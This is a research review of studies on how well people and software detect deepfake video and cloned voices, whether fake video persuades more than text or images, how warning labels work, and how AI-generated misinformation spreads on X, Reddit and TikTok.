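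Nightingale and colleagues had measured a d′ of 0.80 for doctored photographs in one experiment and 0.56 in the other, and the DF26 figure of 0.77 falls within that range. The match is only suggestive, because Nightingale's volunteers had unlimited time with a still picture and Shykula's students saw five seconds of silent video. But if the comparison is roughly right, people can now spot generated video about as well as they could spot an edited photograph in 2017, and moving pictures give less of the extra protection they used to.

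### Cloned voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, the commercial service used to make the fake Biden robocall. In one test, 300 listeners judged whether the voice in each clip was real. They correctly identified 60.8 percent of the clones and 67.4 percent of the real voices, a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.7.

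In another test, 304 people heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, the typical listener said "same person" 83 percent of the time. The figure was 11 percent for two different people with similar voices, so listeners weren't simply agreeing to everything. A clone can therefore pass as a particular person, as fraud and forged political recordings require, more easily than the naturalness test suggests.

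Lavan and colleagues also cloned voices with ElevenLabs but measured a d′ of only 0.10, meaning listeners could barely tell the clones from the originals. They gave the software about four minutes of each voice, whereas Barrington and colleagues used two short recordings, but better clones explain at most part of the low score. Every speaker in Lavan's study read a single sentence aloud, and the researchers removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from all the clips, which makes real speech resemble a clone. Barrington's listeners often mentioned breathing as a clue, and the six real recordings that convinced every listener who heard them contained mouth clicks and plenty of "um" and "ah".

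Telling real from fake may not be a single skill that could improve or decline. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested the same people on faces and voices. Participants did better than chance on both, but being good at spotting fake faces did not amount to a general ability to spot fakes.

### When fakes are rare

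When 1 clip in 100 was fake, the invented even-handed viewer described earlier was right in only about one flag in 43. Real viewers who performed as they did on DF26 would do about as badly. Out of 10,000 clips:

- 100 are fake, and viewers flag 53 of them.
- 9,900 are real, and viewers flag 2,376 of them.

Viewers have called 2,429 clips fake and been right about 53, or roughly 2 percent. With the rates from CelebDF++, where viewers caught three-quarters of the fakes, that share rises only to 3 percent, because almost all the flags would still be on real footage. For even half of the flags to be right, a viewer who catches 52.6 percent of fakes could wrongly reject no more than one real clip in about 190, whereas the students rejected one in four.

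The 1 percent is an assumption, and people in a feed do not stop to judge every clip. They may also become less suspicious when fakes are rare. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested something close to this in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (2022). They made 20 percent of the speeches fake for some participants and 80 percent for others. The difference had little effect on how well people told real from fake, though 20 percent is still far from 1 percent.

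Advice to be more suspicious helps people catch more fakes, but at these rates almost all the additional items they flag as fake are real.

### What helps viewers

Muted five-second clips are close to the worst conditions for a viewer, and several things that the tests remove can improve people's judgment.

Of the cues that help people detect fakes, sound is the best documented. Groh and colleagues showed 501 people speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, half of them fabricated. People were right 57 percent of the time with a transcript, 64 percent with silent video, 81 percent with audio and 86 percent with video and sound. Most Americans have heard both men speak for many hours, which probably explains why sound helped so much. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, which tested 1,276 people, adding sound to 30 clips raised accuracy only from 50.7 to 55.9 percent.

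The high figures for Trump and Biden also depended on how the researchers faked the voices. Impersonators voiced the first set of fakes. In a later experiment, people caught 83 percent of fakes with an actor's voice but 72 percent of those with synthetic speech. Shykula and colleagues muted all the clips in DF26, so it offers no evidence on this point. Sound may help less when a model such as Veo 3.1 generates the voice and the lips together.

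Barrington's listeners also did better on longer clips and on unscripted speech. The clips averaged about five seconds, while the Biden robocall lasted 40 seconds. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, typical accuracy was 57 percent for clips of people reading aloud and 77 percent for clips of people answering a question. Someone who receives a suspicious call can therefore ask an open-ended question, but this isn't possible with a recording that a stranger has posted.

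The effect of context is harder to measure. *As Good as a Coin Toss* imitated a social media feed but left out captions, comments and the chance to look up the source. Outside the experiment, a viewer can check who posted the clip and whether any news outlet has the same footage. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) is about a Reddit forum, r/RealOrAI, whose members examine suspicious items together.

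The evidence on training is mixed. Diel and colleagues found average accuracy of 65 percent in studies that tried to help people by giving feedback, showing a software verdict or exaggerating visible faults. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people improved by about 9 to 15 percentage points in a second round of judging images that had lost quality in transmission or copying.

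Other attempts achieved little:

- Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, let people hear examples of fake speech first, which barely changed their performance.
- Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found an average accuracy of 54 percent on difficult Midjourney pictures and little improvement when people tried again.
- In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a brief course changed listeners' brain responses but not their answers.
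- In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, people who said they knew a lot about synthetic media scored 51.9 percent, and those who knew nothing about it scored 51.1.

Training can only teach people to notice faults that exist, so it probably works best on weaker fakes and has to be redone for each new generator. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) accordingly presents its results as a snapshot of portraits from models available in July 2025.

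Combining several people's judgments has produced larger gains. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, tested 200 people on two sets of face-swapped and similar deepfakes. Individuals averaged 74 percent accuracy on one set and 78 percent on the other. Combining about six ratings per video, with more weight given to the better judges, raised accuracy to 89 and 93 percent.

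Combining several people's judgments works because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. It fails when a clip gives everybody the same wrong impression. Liang and colleagues found 633 generated videos, about 4 percent of the total, that all five of their reviewers called real. Asking more people about the LTX clips in DF26 would not help either if the clips contain no visible signs that they are fake.

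### Software has the same trouble

Automatic detectors also do badly on fakes unlike those they were trained on. Researchers often measure detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip. An AUC of 50 percent is no better than guessing, and 100 percent is perfect.

Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. The detectors scored between 76 and 94 on CelebDF++, but only between 44 and 70 on DF26. Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues (2026), in *SynthForensics*, found that detectors that examine faces scored 27 points lower on average on generated videos than on older manipulated ones, and another 23 points lower when the files were heavily compressed.

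Newer training material helps, though unpredictably. Retraining one detector on clips from HunyuanVideo raised its average score across the DF26 generators from 76 to 82, but retraining it on LTX clips lowered the score to 72. Ordinary handling can also make fakes harder to detect. Liang and colleagues re-encoded their clips, shrank them, cut the frame rate and added a news badge, roughly as a platform or a reposting account might. These changes cut the average share of fakes caught by detectors that specialise in AI-generated video from 46 percent to 1.4 percent.

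People and software fail on different clips. Postiglione and colleagues found that people's errors were mostly accepting good fakes, while software's were mostly rejecting real videos. On the set with better picture quality, combining their judgments raised accuracy to 94 percent. The LTX clips that Shykula's students could not tell from real footage were among the easier ones for software, with three of the detectors scoring between 80 and 84 on them.

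## Whether fake video persuades more than a fake picture or text

A viewer can mistake a fake video for a genuine one without changing their mind about anything. To find out whether video persuades more than other media, researchers have to present the same false claim to some people as a video and to others as text, audio or a picture, then compare the groups.

Most people would expect fake video to persuade more than a fake picture or text. The usual psychological explanation is the realism heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people trust pictures and sound because they resemble the real world. *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation* (Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar.

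Video could persuade people more than a picture or text in two ways. It could make them more certain that an event happened, for instance that a senator said something. Or it could change their attitudes, such as how much they like the senator or which policy they support. Someone who watches a genuine speech may be sure that the senator gave it and still disagree with it.

### Genuine footage against text

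Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, used real videos to compare how believable and how persuasive video and text are. Their two experiments included 7,609 Americans and used persuasive political messages drawn from 72 clips. For each message, participants were randomly assigned to watch the video, read a detailed transcript or get no message. People who watched the video were clearly more likely than those who read the transcript to believe that the event had happened, but their attitudes and intentions moved only slightly further.

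The difference in attitudes between people who watched a video and people who read its transcript was at most about as large as the difference between people who read the transcript and people who saw no message. Video may therefore have nearly doubled the effect of the words, but the effect was small in both formats. Wittenberg told MIT News that researchers had to answer basic questions like this one before they could work out how to combat deepfakes.

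*Let's Get Reel* (2026) tested whether AI-generated videos would make survey experiments on foreign policy more vivid. It presented a scenario as an AI-generated video, long text with AI-generated images, long text alone, or short text. The video moved emotions and policy preferences about as much as the long text alone and marginally less than the text with images. All three had a larger effect than the short text. The amount of detail seems to have mattered more than the medium, so comparing a one-minute video with a one-line headline may make video look more powerful than it is.

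### The same false claim in several media

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested invented scandals about Elizabeth Warren, who had run for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. They made a deepfake of her with a professional actor and industry partners. In autumn 2020, a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the primary candidates. Some feeds also contained a Warren scandal as a video, an audio clip, a text story or a skit that openly used an impersonator. Others contained a campaign attack advertisement or only the real stories.

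The video and the text each deceived 42 percent of the people who were shown them, and the audio deceived 44 percent, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 950 people, and the margin of error on the gap between two of them was about four and a half points. The researchers could therefore have missed a small advantage for video but not a large one. The video also made people feel slightly worse about Warren, but its effect was not significantly larger than that of the audio, the text or the attack advertisement.

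One explanation for the tie is that people judged the story and paid little attention to the medium. In a second task, the same participants watched eight news clips and tried to pick out the fakes. They recognised a deepfake of Donald Trump announcing his resignation 89 percent of the time, but one of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about a tax plan only 21 percent of the time. Lucas thinks party loyalty matters too, because people doubt a scandal that reflects badly on their own side regardless of the evidence.

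Other researchers have also found little advantage for deepfakes. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an Irish experiment that used damaging but plausible stories about Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, and Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader. Participants heard, watched or read a fake story among true ones, then said whether they remembered the event and what they thought of the politicians. The deepfakes fooled some participants but were not clearly more effective than text. According to Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories*, Gillian Murphy, who led an earlier study of false memories, saw no "uniquely powerful threat" in deepfakes compared with older kinds of misinformation.

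In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) tested false claims on 982 Americans. The claims were about the 2014 disappearance of the Malaysian airliner MH370 and the Russian invasion of Ukraine, and participants saw them as text, with AI-generated still images or with miscaptioned video. People found the miscaptioned video more credible than the text or the images for Ukraine, but all the versions were equally credible for MH370.

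Hameleers and van der Meer suggest that video taken out of context is especially plausible as evidence on polarising issues. Familiarity may also have helped, since viewers have seen a lot of real footage from Ukraine and none of the airliner's last moments. The successful video was real footage with a false caption, so the result does not show that AI-generated video would have had the same advantage.

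*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports the strongest evidence that video does more damage than text. Its 2,085 participants saw false claims that an innocent politician was involved in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The fake videos affected participants' emotions and lowered their opinion of the politician and their willingness to vote for him or her. The text versions did no substantial damage. A cheapfake worked as well as a deepfake, so any advantage came from video in general and not from machine learning.

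It is not clear why Dan's result differs from Barari's. Barari's main comparison used only Warren, and many Americans already had firm views about her that a new scandal might hardly change, whether in video or another form. Dan used several scandals. Video may be more persuasive for some kinds of accusation than for others, but nobody has tested enough kinds side by side to know which.

### When viewers know that a video is fake

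A fake might also do damage after viewers learn what it is. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute video that seemed to show John Carter, an invented local official, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some first read a warning that this video had been identified as a deepfake. Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

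The second experiment included an unaltered recording of an actor playing a scene and a deepfake of the same scene, made by swapping the actor's face. In a control version, noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession.

| What people saw | Average guilt rating | Judged him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Video with the confession drowned out | −0.29 | 10% |
| Deepfake, warning about this video | 0.62 | 47% |
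| Deepfake, general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 63% |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 86% |
| Real recording, falsely labelled a deepfake | 1.29 | 66% |
| Real recording, no warning | 2.18 | 90% |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the average guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control. With the specific warning, the increase was 0.91, so the warning removed a little over 60 percent of the effect. The general warning lowered the ratings by almost as much, even though it did not make people more likely to think this particular video was fake. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so small differences between the rows mean little.

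Some people did not believe the warning, but this does not fully explain the remaining effect. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the warning and the deepfake agreed that the video was fake. Of those, 28 still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it. The third experiment used a different technique and a milder offence, with an AI-generated video of an invented vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Half of the people who knew it was a deepfake still believed she had eaten meat. These subgroup results are less reliable than the full comparisons, because people who accept a warning may differ in other ways from people who do not.

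The participants may also have treated the confession as part of a story, just as film audiences regard a character as a murderer while knowing that the actor is innocent. That would have been reasonable, since Carter does not exist, so nobody could look him up, and the video was nearly all the information they had. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign in the participants' written explanations that they had done so, but accept that they cannot rule it out.

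Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, repeated the test with larger groups. Each of their two experiments had 1,250 British participants, who read a 399-word briefing on an invented hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. A warning lowered viewers' ratings of the politician's guilt, but the ratings stayed well above those of people who had read only the briefing. In the second experiment, some participants also heard a voiceover describing the witness as a publicity-seeker with convictions for fraud. The voiceover and warning together reduced the effect of the accusation by only about half. Warned participants also trusted the voiceover less.

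Neither team tested the same confession or accusation in writing. Psychologists have long known that people keep relying on written claims after reading a clear correction, which they call the continued influence effect. One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in the story, such as who was driving if the politician was not, and people fill it with the discredited claim. The experiments therefore show that labelled fakes still influence people, but not that labelled videos do so more than labelled text.

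### Real politicians and fading damage

*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), published in *Communication Research*, used real politicians, which answers some of the objections to using invented ones. Michael Hameleers, Toni van der Meer, Marina Tulin and Tom Dobber ran parallel experiments in the United States and the Netherlands with more than 3,000 adults. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol in January 2021, and the Dutch one showed the Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Other participants watched genuine speeches.

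In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026), people found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, yet thought less of Pelosi and Buma after watching them. The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters, probably because opponents' ratings were already near the bottom. Political views did not change, and Americans who saw the Pelosi video did not become more sympathetic to the riot. In an earlier Dutch experiment, *Do microtargeted deepfakes have real effects on political attitudes?*, a deepfake also lowered opinions of a politician, but not of his party.

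Petrova's headline overstates the finding. Even if the average believability rating was low, a minority could have believed the video and come to think much less of Pelosi. The researchers could only show that people who disbelieved it also thought less of her by analyzing them separately, which raises the same subgroup problem that Clark and Lewandowsky faced.

Participants who read a point-by-point fact-check straight after the video became less likely to believe the footage, but the fact-check did not restore the politician's reputation. A media-literacy warning beforehand, with tips on questioning sources, had almost no effect. In Dan's experiment, however, a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes eliminated it.

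Whether people believed the videos may explain the difference. If Dan's videos did harm by convincing people that a scandal had happened, a fact-check could undo the harm by convincing them that it hadn't. Few people believed the Pelosi video to begin with, so a fact-check had little belief to correct, and something else must have lowered viewers' opinion of her. This is a guess, since nobody has tested both sets of videos with the same fact-check.

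The damage was also mostly temporary. The researchers surveyed participants at the start, two days later and three days after that, and by the last survey opinions of Pelosi and Buma had largely recovered. Seeing the deepfake twice increased the damage among the Americans, though it did not make the video more believable. A single viewing therefore seems to do little lasting harm, but an attacker who could show the same voters a clip repeatedly until election day might do more.

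### What labels do to true and false items

Experiments on labels mostly use still pictures, and the wording of the label matters a good deal. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans posts with AI-generated images that fact-checkers or journalists had identified as misleading. Each participant saw one post, with or without a label, and said how likely they were to share it or react to it. They then did an unrelated task and rated the post's claim.

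Labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. An effect of 0.25 means that the typical person who saw a label was more sceptical than about 60% of people who saw none. In the first experiment, labelling a picture "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14, calling it manipulated lowered belief by 0.27, and calling it false lowered belief by 0.23. In the second, a label that said the picture was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. The plain AI label had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post. People may have concluded that a generated picture could still illustrate something true, or they may not have cared.

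Who applies a warning label may not matter much. Weikmann and colleagues showed 1,018 Dutch participants AI-generated images about climate change and immigration, with a warning from an automated system, fact-checkers or other users in the style of Community Notes. The three sources did not differ significantly overall, and labelling had limited impact. The users' notes worked best on immigration, especially among people with strong anti-migrant views.

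An AI label can also lower belief in things that are true. Indicator's *Prevalence, effects, formats, and labeling of AI-generated deceptive content* summarises two studies that found this. Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed more than 1,300 people in Europe and the United States and found that labels made them slightly more likely to think a post was false, including when it was true, and hardly improved their judgement. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that labelling news headlines "generated by AI" lowered their perceived accuracy by 2.66 percentage points, whether or not the headlines were true. The label "false" lowered it by 9.33 points.

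Teaching people about AI can do the same. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people videos explaining how programs such as ChatGPT and Midjourney can produce disinformation. Participants then called more news false but were no better at telling true news from false.

### Growing scepticism toward pictures

The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment, covering 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. People rated AI-generated text as more accurate and credible in recent studies than in earlier ones, but were more sceptical of visual fakes, including deepfakes.

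Valenzuela and Herasimenka, who work with the panel, conclude that text is now the more immediate danger. They attribute the scepticism to public awareness, since mistakes such as seven-fingered hands have made AI pictures a joke. The most reliable countermeasure was to give people short explanations beforehand of how AI systems produce content, along with reminders that the systems make errors. This lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations.

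The trend is hard to reconcile with the DF26 test, in which students missed about half of the clips from recent generators and did much better on older fakes. But viewers can grow more sceptical without getting better at spotting fakes, and they will then trust genuine pictures less too. Valenzuela and Herasimenka acknowledge that research takes years while new generators appear within months, so many of the visual fakes in the meta-analysis were probably worse than what anyone can make now. Comparing early studies with late ones is also a weak test of the trend, as it is of people's skill at spotting fakes.

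### What better generators could change

Many of the fakes in these experiments had visible or audible faults. Barari's fakes date from 2020. The Pelosi and Buma videos, from 2021, had small visual glitches and used voice actors. Wegmann and colleagues, who did their fieldwork in 2023, gave their lecturer an animated face only 256 pixels square. They found that such faults made the lecture less credible but did not stop people learning from it. Spearing and colleagues found that British participants doubted a deepfake with a British accent more than one with an Indian accent, perhaps because they could hear mistakes more easily in a familiar accent.

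Removing the faults should make fake video more believable, so video could come out ahead in an experiment like Barari's, where it tied. There is less room to increase its effect on attitudes, because a perfect fake can look no more real than a genuine recording, and genuine recordings changed attitudes only slightly more than transcripts did. The invented official's deepfake confession was already almost as convincing as the real recording (2.14 against 2.18), so a better deepfake could hardly have raised the rating.

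That ceiling comes from ordinary political messages, though. Wittenberg's clips did not include invented massacres or missile strikes, and a video of a massacre may well affect people more than a paragraph about one. Nobody has yet published a comparison of a generated video of an atrocity with a written report of it.

People skip most of what they see in a feed, but participants in these experiments had to watch, and Clark and Lewandowsky excluded anyone who could not answer a question about the content. If people stop for videos more often than for headlines, video could persuade more people in total without persuading each viewer any more, and experiments with compulsory viewing would not detect this. Compulsory viewing also makes warnings look more effective than they would be in a feed. Spearing and colleagues showed theirs alone on the screen for at least five seconds, while a label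 under a real post is easy to overlook.

Warning labels may also work less well on better fakes. In Clark and Lewandowsky's third experiment, 30 of the people who saw a warning and the deepfake agreed that it was fake. Only 6 of them mentioned the warning as a reason, while 24 pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect. The deepfake led 88 percent of people to believe the influencer's confession without a warning and 56 percent with one. A genuine recording, which is a fair stand-in for a fake without defects, led 83 percent to believe it without a warning and 79 percent with a false one.

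## Whether synthetic media spreads further than edited photographs

View counts cannot show whether today's fakes spread further than the doctored photographs of the 1990s and 2000s. Those photographs travelled in print or by email to the sender's contacts, and nobody counted the forwards. Social media platforms now recommend posts to strangers and count every appearance. A doctored photograph from 2001, posted unaltered on X today, might well reach more people than it did originally.

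A fairer test compares different kinds of fake on the same platform in the same months. On X, AI-generated images become very popular more often than edited images do. AI-generated videos do so only slightly more often than edited videos, if at all. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of AI-generated video with edited photographs, though other results allow a rough estimate.

### Kinds of fake on X

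The largest comparison uses CONVEX, a dataset that Chrysidis and colleagues built from Community Notes. They started with 1.8 million notes, written up to January 2026, that called a post misleading. They kept notes containing words for pictures or video, such as "screenshot" and "footage", and discarded posts that were no longer available, which left 66,135 image entries and 86,131 video entries.

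To sort the entries, the researchers searched each note for phrases such as "photoshopped" or "created with AI". They also had Gemma 3, a Google model that processes text and images, classify each entry. If the two methods disagreed, the model classified the entry again and the researchers used the majority label. In a hand check of 600 entries, 87 to 95 percent of the labels matched, depending on the category.

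The line between edited and AI-generated media is less clear than those figures suggest. Chrysidis and colleagues list "face swap" among the phrases for edited media and "deepfake" among those for AI-generated media, so two notes about the same clip could point to different categories. The model also received no frames from posts that contained only video, so it had to rely on the text.

The researchers measured popularity by adding up each post's reposts, likes and replies. They called a post viral if its total was in the top 1 percent for that month, ranking images and videos separately. A category's virality share is its share of the viral posts divided by its share of all flagged posts. For example, if AI-generated images made up 10 percent of a month's flagged images and 15 percent of the viral ones, their virality share would be 1.5.

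| Category | Share of flagged entries | Virality share | Approximate share of viral entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned images | 60.2% | 0.91 | 53% |
| Edited images | 23.3% | 1.02 | 23% |
| AI-generated images | 16.3% | 1.56 | 24% |
| Miscaptioned videos | 75.6% | 0.97 | 73% |
| Edited videos | 9.3% | 1.13 | 11% |
| AI-generated videos | 12.8% | 1.25 | 16% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, scaled to add up to 100. It is approximate because the virality shares are averages of monthly figures, while the shares of flagged entries cover the whole period.

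AI-generated images were about one and a half times as likely as edited ones to go viral, but there were fewer of them, so the two categories produced about the same number of viral posts. Nearly three-quarters of the viral misleading videos on X were miscaptioned footage, which outnumbered AI-generated clips by four or five to one.

The gap between AI-generated and edited video is too small to be sure of. The top 1 percent of the video entries is about 860 entries over more than two years, and edited videos filled roughly 90 of those places. They would have filled about 100 if they had matched the virality share of AI-generated videos, and a difference of ten could easily be chance. Edited images filled 157 places, compared with 240 if they had matched AI-generated images, and that difference is much harder to attribute to chance. Each entry pairs one note with one post, so a popular post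 with several notes may be counted more than once, which would make all these figures less certain.

### Reposts, likes and impressions

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, collected 82,076 misleading posts from January 2023 to January 2025, each with a note that raters had found helpful. They used Gemma 3 to pick out the notes that mentioned AI, and so identified 6,024 posts, or 7.3 percent, as AI-generated.

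These posts did better on every measure, but they also differed from the others in ways that could affect their popularity. For instance, they more often contained pictures or video and were more often about entertainment. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that adjusted for each post's topic, tone, believability, harmfulness, media type and month, and for the account's age, number of followers and verification status.

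| Advantage of AI-generated posts | Simple average | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 40% | 12% |
| Reposts | 17% | 16% |
| Likes | 48% | 19% |

The adjusted figures suggest that AI fakes had a real but modest advantage, and that viewers did not find them much more worth sharing. An AI-generated post with 12 percent more impressions and 16 percent more reposts got only about 3 percent more reposts per impression, and about 6 percent more likes. Most of the advantage came from being shown more often. But cause and effect are hard to separate, because each repost puts the post in front of more people.

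This dataset has 823 million likes and 115 million reposts, a ratio of about seven to one. CONVEX adds the two together, so its virality share mainly measures likes. This probably overstates how widely AI-generated media spread, because its lead was larger in likes than in reposts even after the adjustment.

The accounts that posted AI fakes were smaller, averaging 596,000 followers against 882,000 for the rest, though a few very large accounts raise both averages. They were also about a year and four months younger. Gemma 3 rated the AI-generated posts as less believable, giving 77 percent of them the lowest of three ratings, compared with 62 percent of the other posts. The researchers had told the model that every post was misleading, so its ratings reflect how plausible the posts seemed given that information and do not measure how many people were fooled. Still, three trained coders who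 judged pairs of posts with opposite labels mostly agreed with the model.

### AI-generated video against edited photographs

CONVEX ranks images and videos separately, so it never compares an AI-generated video with an edited photograph. Drolsbach and colleagues put both kinds of media into one model, which allows an estimate. Posts with images received 30 percent more reposts than posts without media, and posts with videos received 46 percent more, so videos had about 12 percent more than images. Multiplying this by the 16 percent advantage for AI-generated posts gives an estimate of about 30 percent more reposts for an AI-generated video than for an image made without AI, all else being equal.

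The 30 percent estimate has two weaknesses. The images made without AI include miscaptioned photographs, which probably outnumber the edited ones. The calculation also assumes that AI increases the spread of pictures and videos equally, while CONVEX suggests that it helps pictures more. If so, 30 percent is too high. Motion and AI each seem to increase spread a little, but there is no sign that together they multiply an audience several times over.

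An older study, *The spread of synthetic media on X* (Corsi, Marino and Wong, 2024), compared AI-generated images and videos and found that videos had higher median views. It identified only 556 posts with synthetic media in the Community Notes data for December 2022 to September 2023, but they had more than 1.5 billion views. The number of posts jumped in March 2023, after the release of the image generator Midjourney V5, which people used to make the widely shared picture of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket.

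Corsi and colleagues also report that images were significantly more likely to go viral, which they define as having at least ten times the typical ratio of views to followers. But images made up 76.4 percent of posts and 77 percent of viral posts, so any difference was tiny. One of the most-viewed images, of an imaginary Netflix-themed restaurant, had 69 million views. Most of the images were harmless or satirical, while 58 percent of the videos were political, including one in which Joe Biden appeared to announce a military draft.

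### Fakes off X

Evidence from other platforms is thinner. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, reports in *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* that TikTok had the highest share of misinformation posts with AI-generated images or video, at 24 percent. TikTok also accounted for 69 percent of the roughly 34 million views of AI-generated misinformation in the whole sample. Results from X may therefore understate how common AI fakes are on platforms built around short videos, but these figures don't show whether an AI fake on TikTok spreads further than an edited one.

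Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025), in *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, studied 5,660 Reddit posts and traced how people reposted them within and between five forums. Software labelled each post as containing misinformation, an AI-generated image, both or neither. Posts with an AI-generated image but no misinformation had the lowest average score (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes), at 1,809. Posts with misinformation but no AI-generated image averaged 35,567, and posts with both averaged 22,991. But posts with both belonged to the longest chains of reposts, averaging 27 posts, compared with 5 for AI images alone and fewer than 3 for misinformation alone.

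The method casts doubt on the conclusion that AI makes misinformation last longer. The software's misinformation labels matched human judgement only about 80 percent of the time. The strongest predictors of a long chain were the numbers of posts labelled as misinformation or AI-generated, but longer chains have more posts to label. If one labelled post was enough to mark a whole chain, long chains would also have been more likely to get both labels.

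*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster, found that AI was a confirmed or suspected factor in 24 percent of Full Fact's checks between January 2025 and March 2026. A year earlier the figure would have been 8 percent. The increase partly reflects suspected rather than confirmed cases. Full Fact concluded outright that AI was involved in 33 of the 112 checks in the study, and used "almost certainly" or similar wording in 13. It was less sure about the remaining 66, often because a fake voice could have been a skilled impersonator.

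Still images could get as many views as videos. Of the 112 items, 66 were videos and 46 were images, and 22 of the 112 reached a million views. The most viewed item, with more than 11 million views on X, was a still image that purported to show a protest in Turkey. A retired American general's post of an AI-altered picture of the shooting of a protester, Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis had more than 9 million views. The original picture recorded a real event, so the altered version could count as either a doctored photograph or synthetic media. As more people use AI to edit photographs, comparisons between the two categories will be less meaningful.

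Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues also assessed whether each item could do harm, by asking whether the claim was substantially false, whether enough people believed it to matter, and whether those people could act on it and might want to. They judged that 46 of the 112 items had real potential to contribute to a specific harm, such as financial loss, abuse or unrest, and that the other 66 had little or none. In 24 of those 66, too few people believed the claim. The researchers did not trace actual harm.

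View counts were a poor guide to this potential, since more than half of the items with a million views had little or none. A fake video of the Conservative MP George Freeman announcing his defection to Reform UK had only about 2,000 views, yet it came up at Prime Minister's Questions in parliament.

### What flagged posts leave out

All the results from X depend on somebody having written a note, and notes go mainly to popular posts. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of how people on X use the platform's chatbot, found that a post's visibility and engagement were better predictors of whether it attracted notes than its author's characteristics. Fakes that almost nobody saw are therefore mostly missing from the data.

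This could distort the comparison, because users may not flag every kind of fake in the same way. Suppose there are 1,000 edited pictures and 1,000 AI-generated ones, and that in each group 900 pictures get 100 likes and 100 get 10,000. Both groups average 1,090 likes. Users flag 60 percent of the popular pictures in each group. They also flag 20 percent of the unpopular edited pictures, but only 5 percent of the unpopular AI-generated ones, because most of those look like harmless jokes. The flagged edited pictures then average 2,575 likes and the flagged AI-generated ones 5,757. A researcher who looked only at flagged pictures would conclude that the AI-generated ones were more than twice as popular.

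The size of this effect is unknown. In CONVEX, AI-generated posts received fewer notes each than other posts and got their first one later. Both findings fit the effect and suggest that users were slower to object to AI-generated posts. A moderate difference in flagging could produce a gap as large as that between 1.56 and 1.02.

The data could also understate the reach of AI-generated media if the most convincing AI fakes spread the furthest but never receive a note. Drolsbach and colleagues required a note that raters had agreed was helpful, so they probably miss more of these fakes than Chrysidis and colleagues do.

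A better study would sample posts at random, whether or not they had been flagged, and have people classify them without seeing how popular they were. Misleading posts are a small share of all posts, so the study would need far more data from the platforms than researchers usually get.

### Why AI fakes might do better

If AI fakes do have an advantage, there are several possible reasons for it, and the evidence for them is uneven.

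The simplest explanation is that people are making more synthetic media. Full Fact suspected AI in four of the checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 of those it published in October 2025 (*Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025*, 2025). In CONVEX, the number of edited posts each month stayed fairly steady while the number of AI-generated posts climbed, with jumps after the releases of Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. Money is one motive. Science Feedback found that more than one in five of the low-credibility Facebook accounts eligible to earn advertising money appeared to be doing so.

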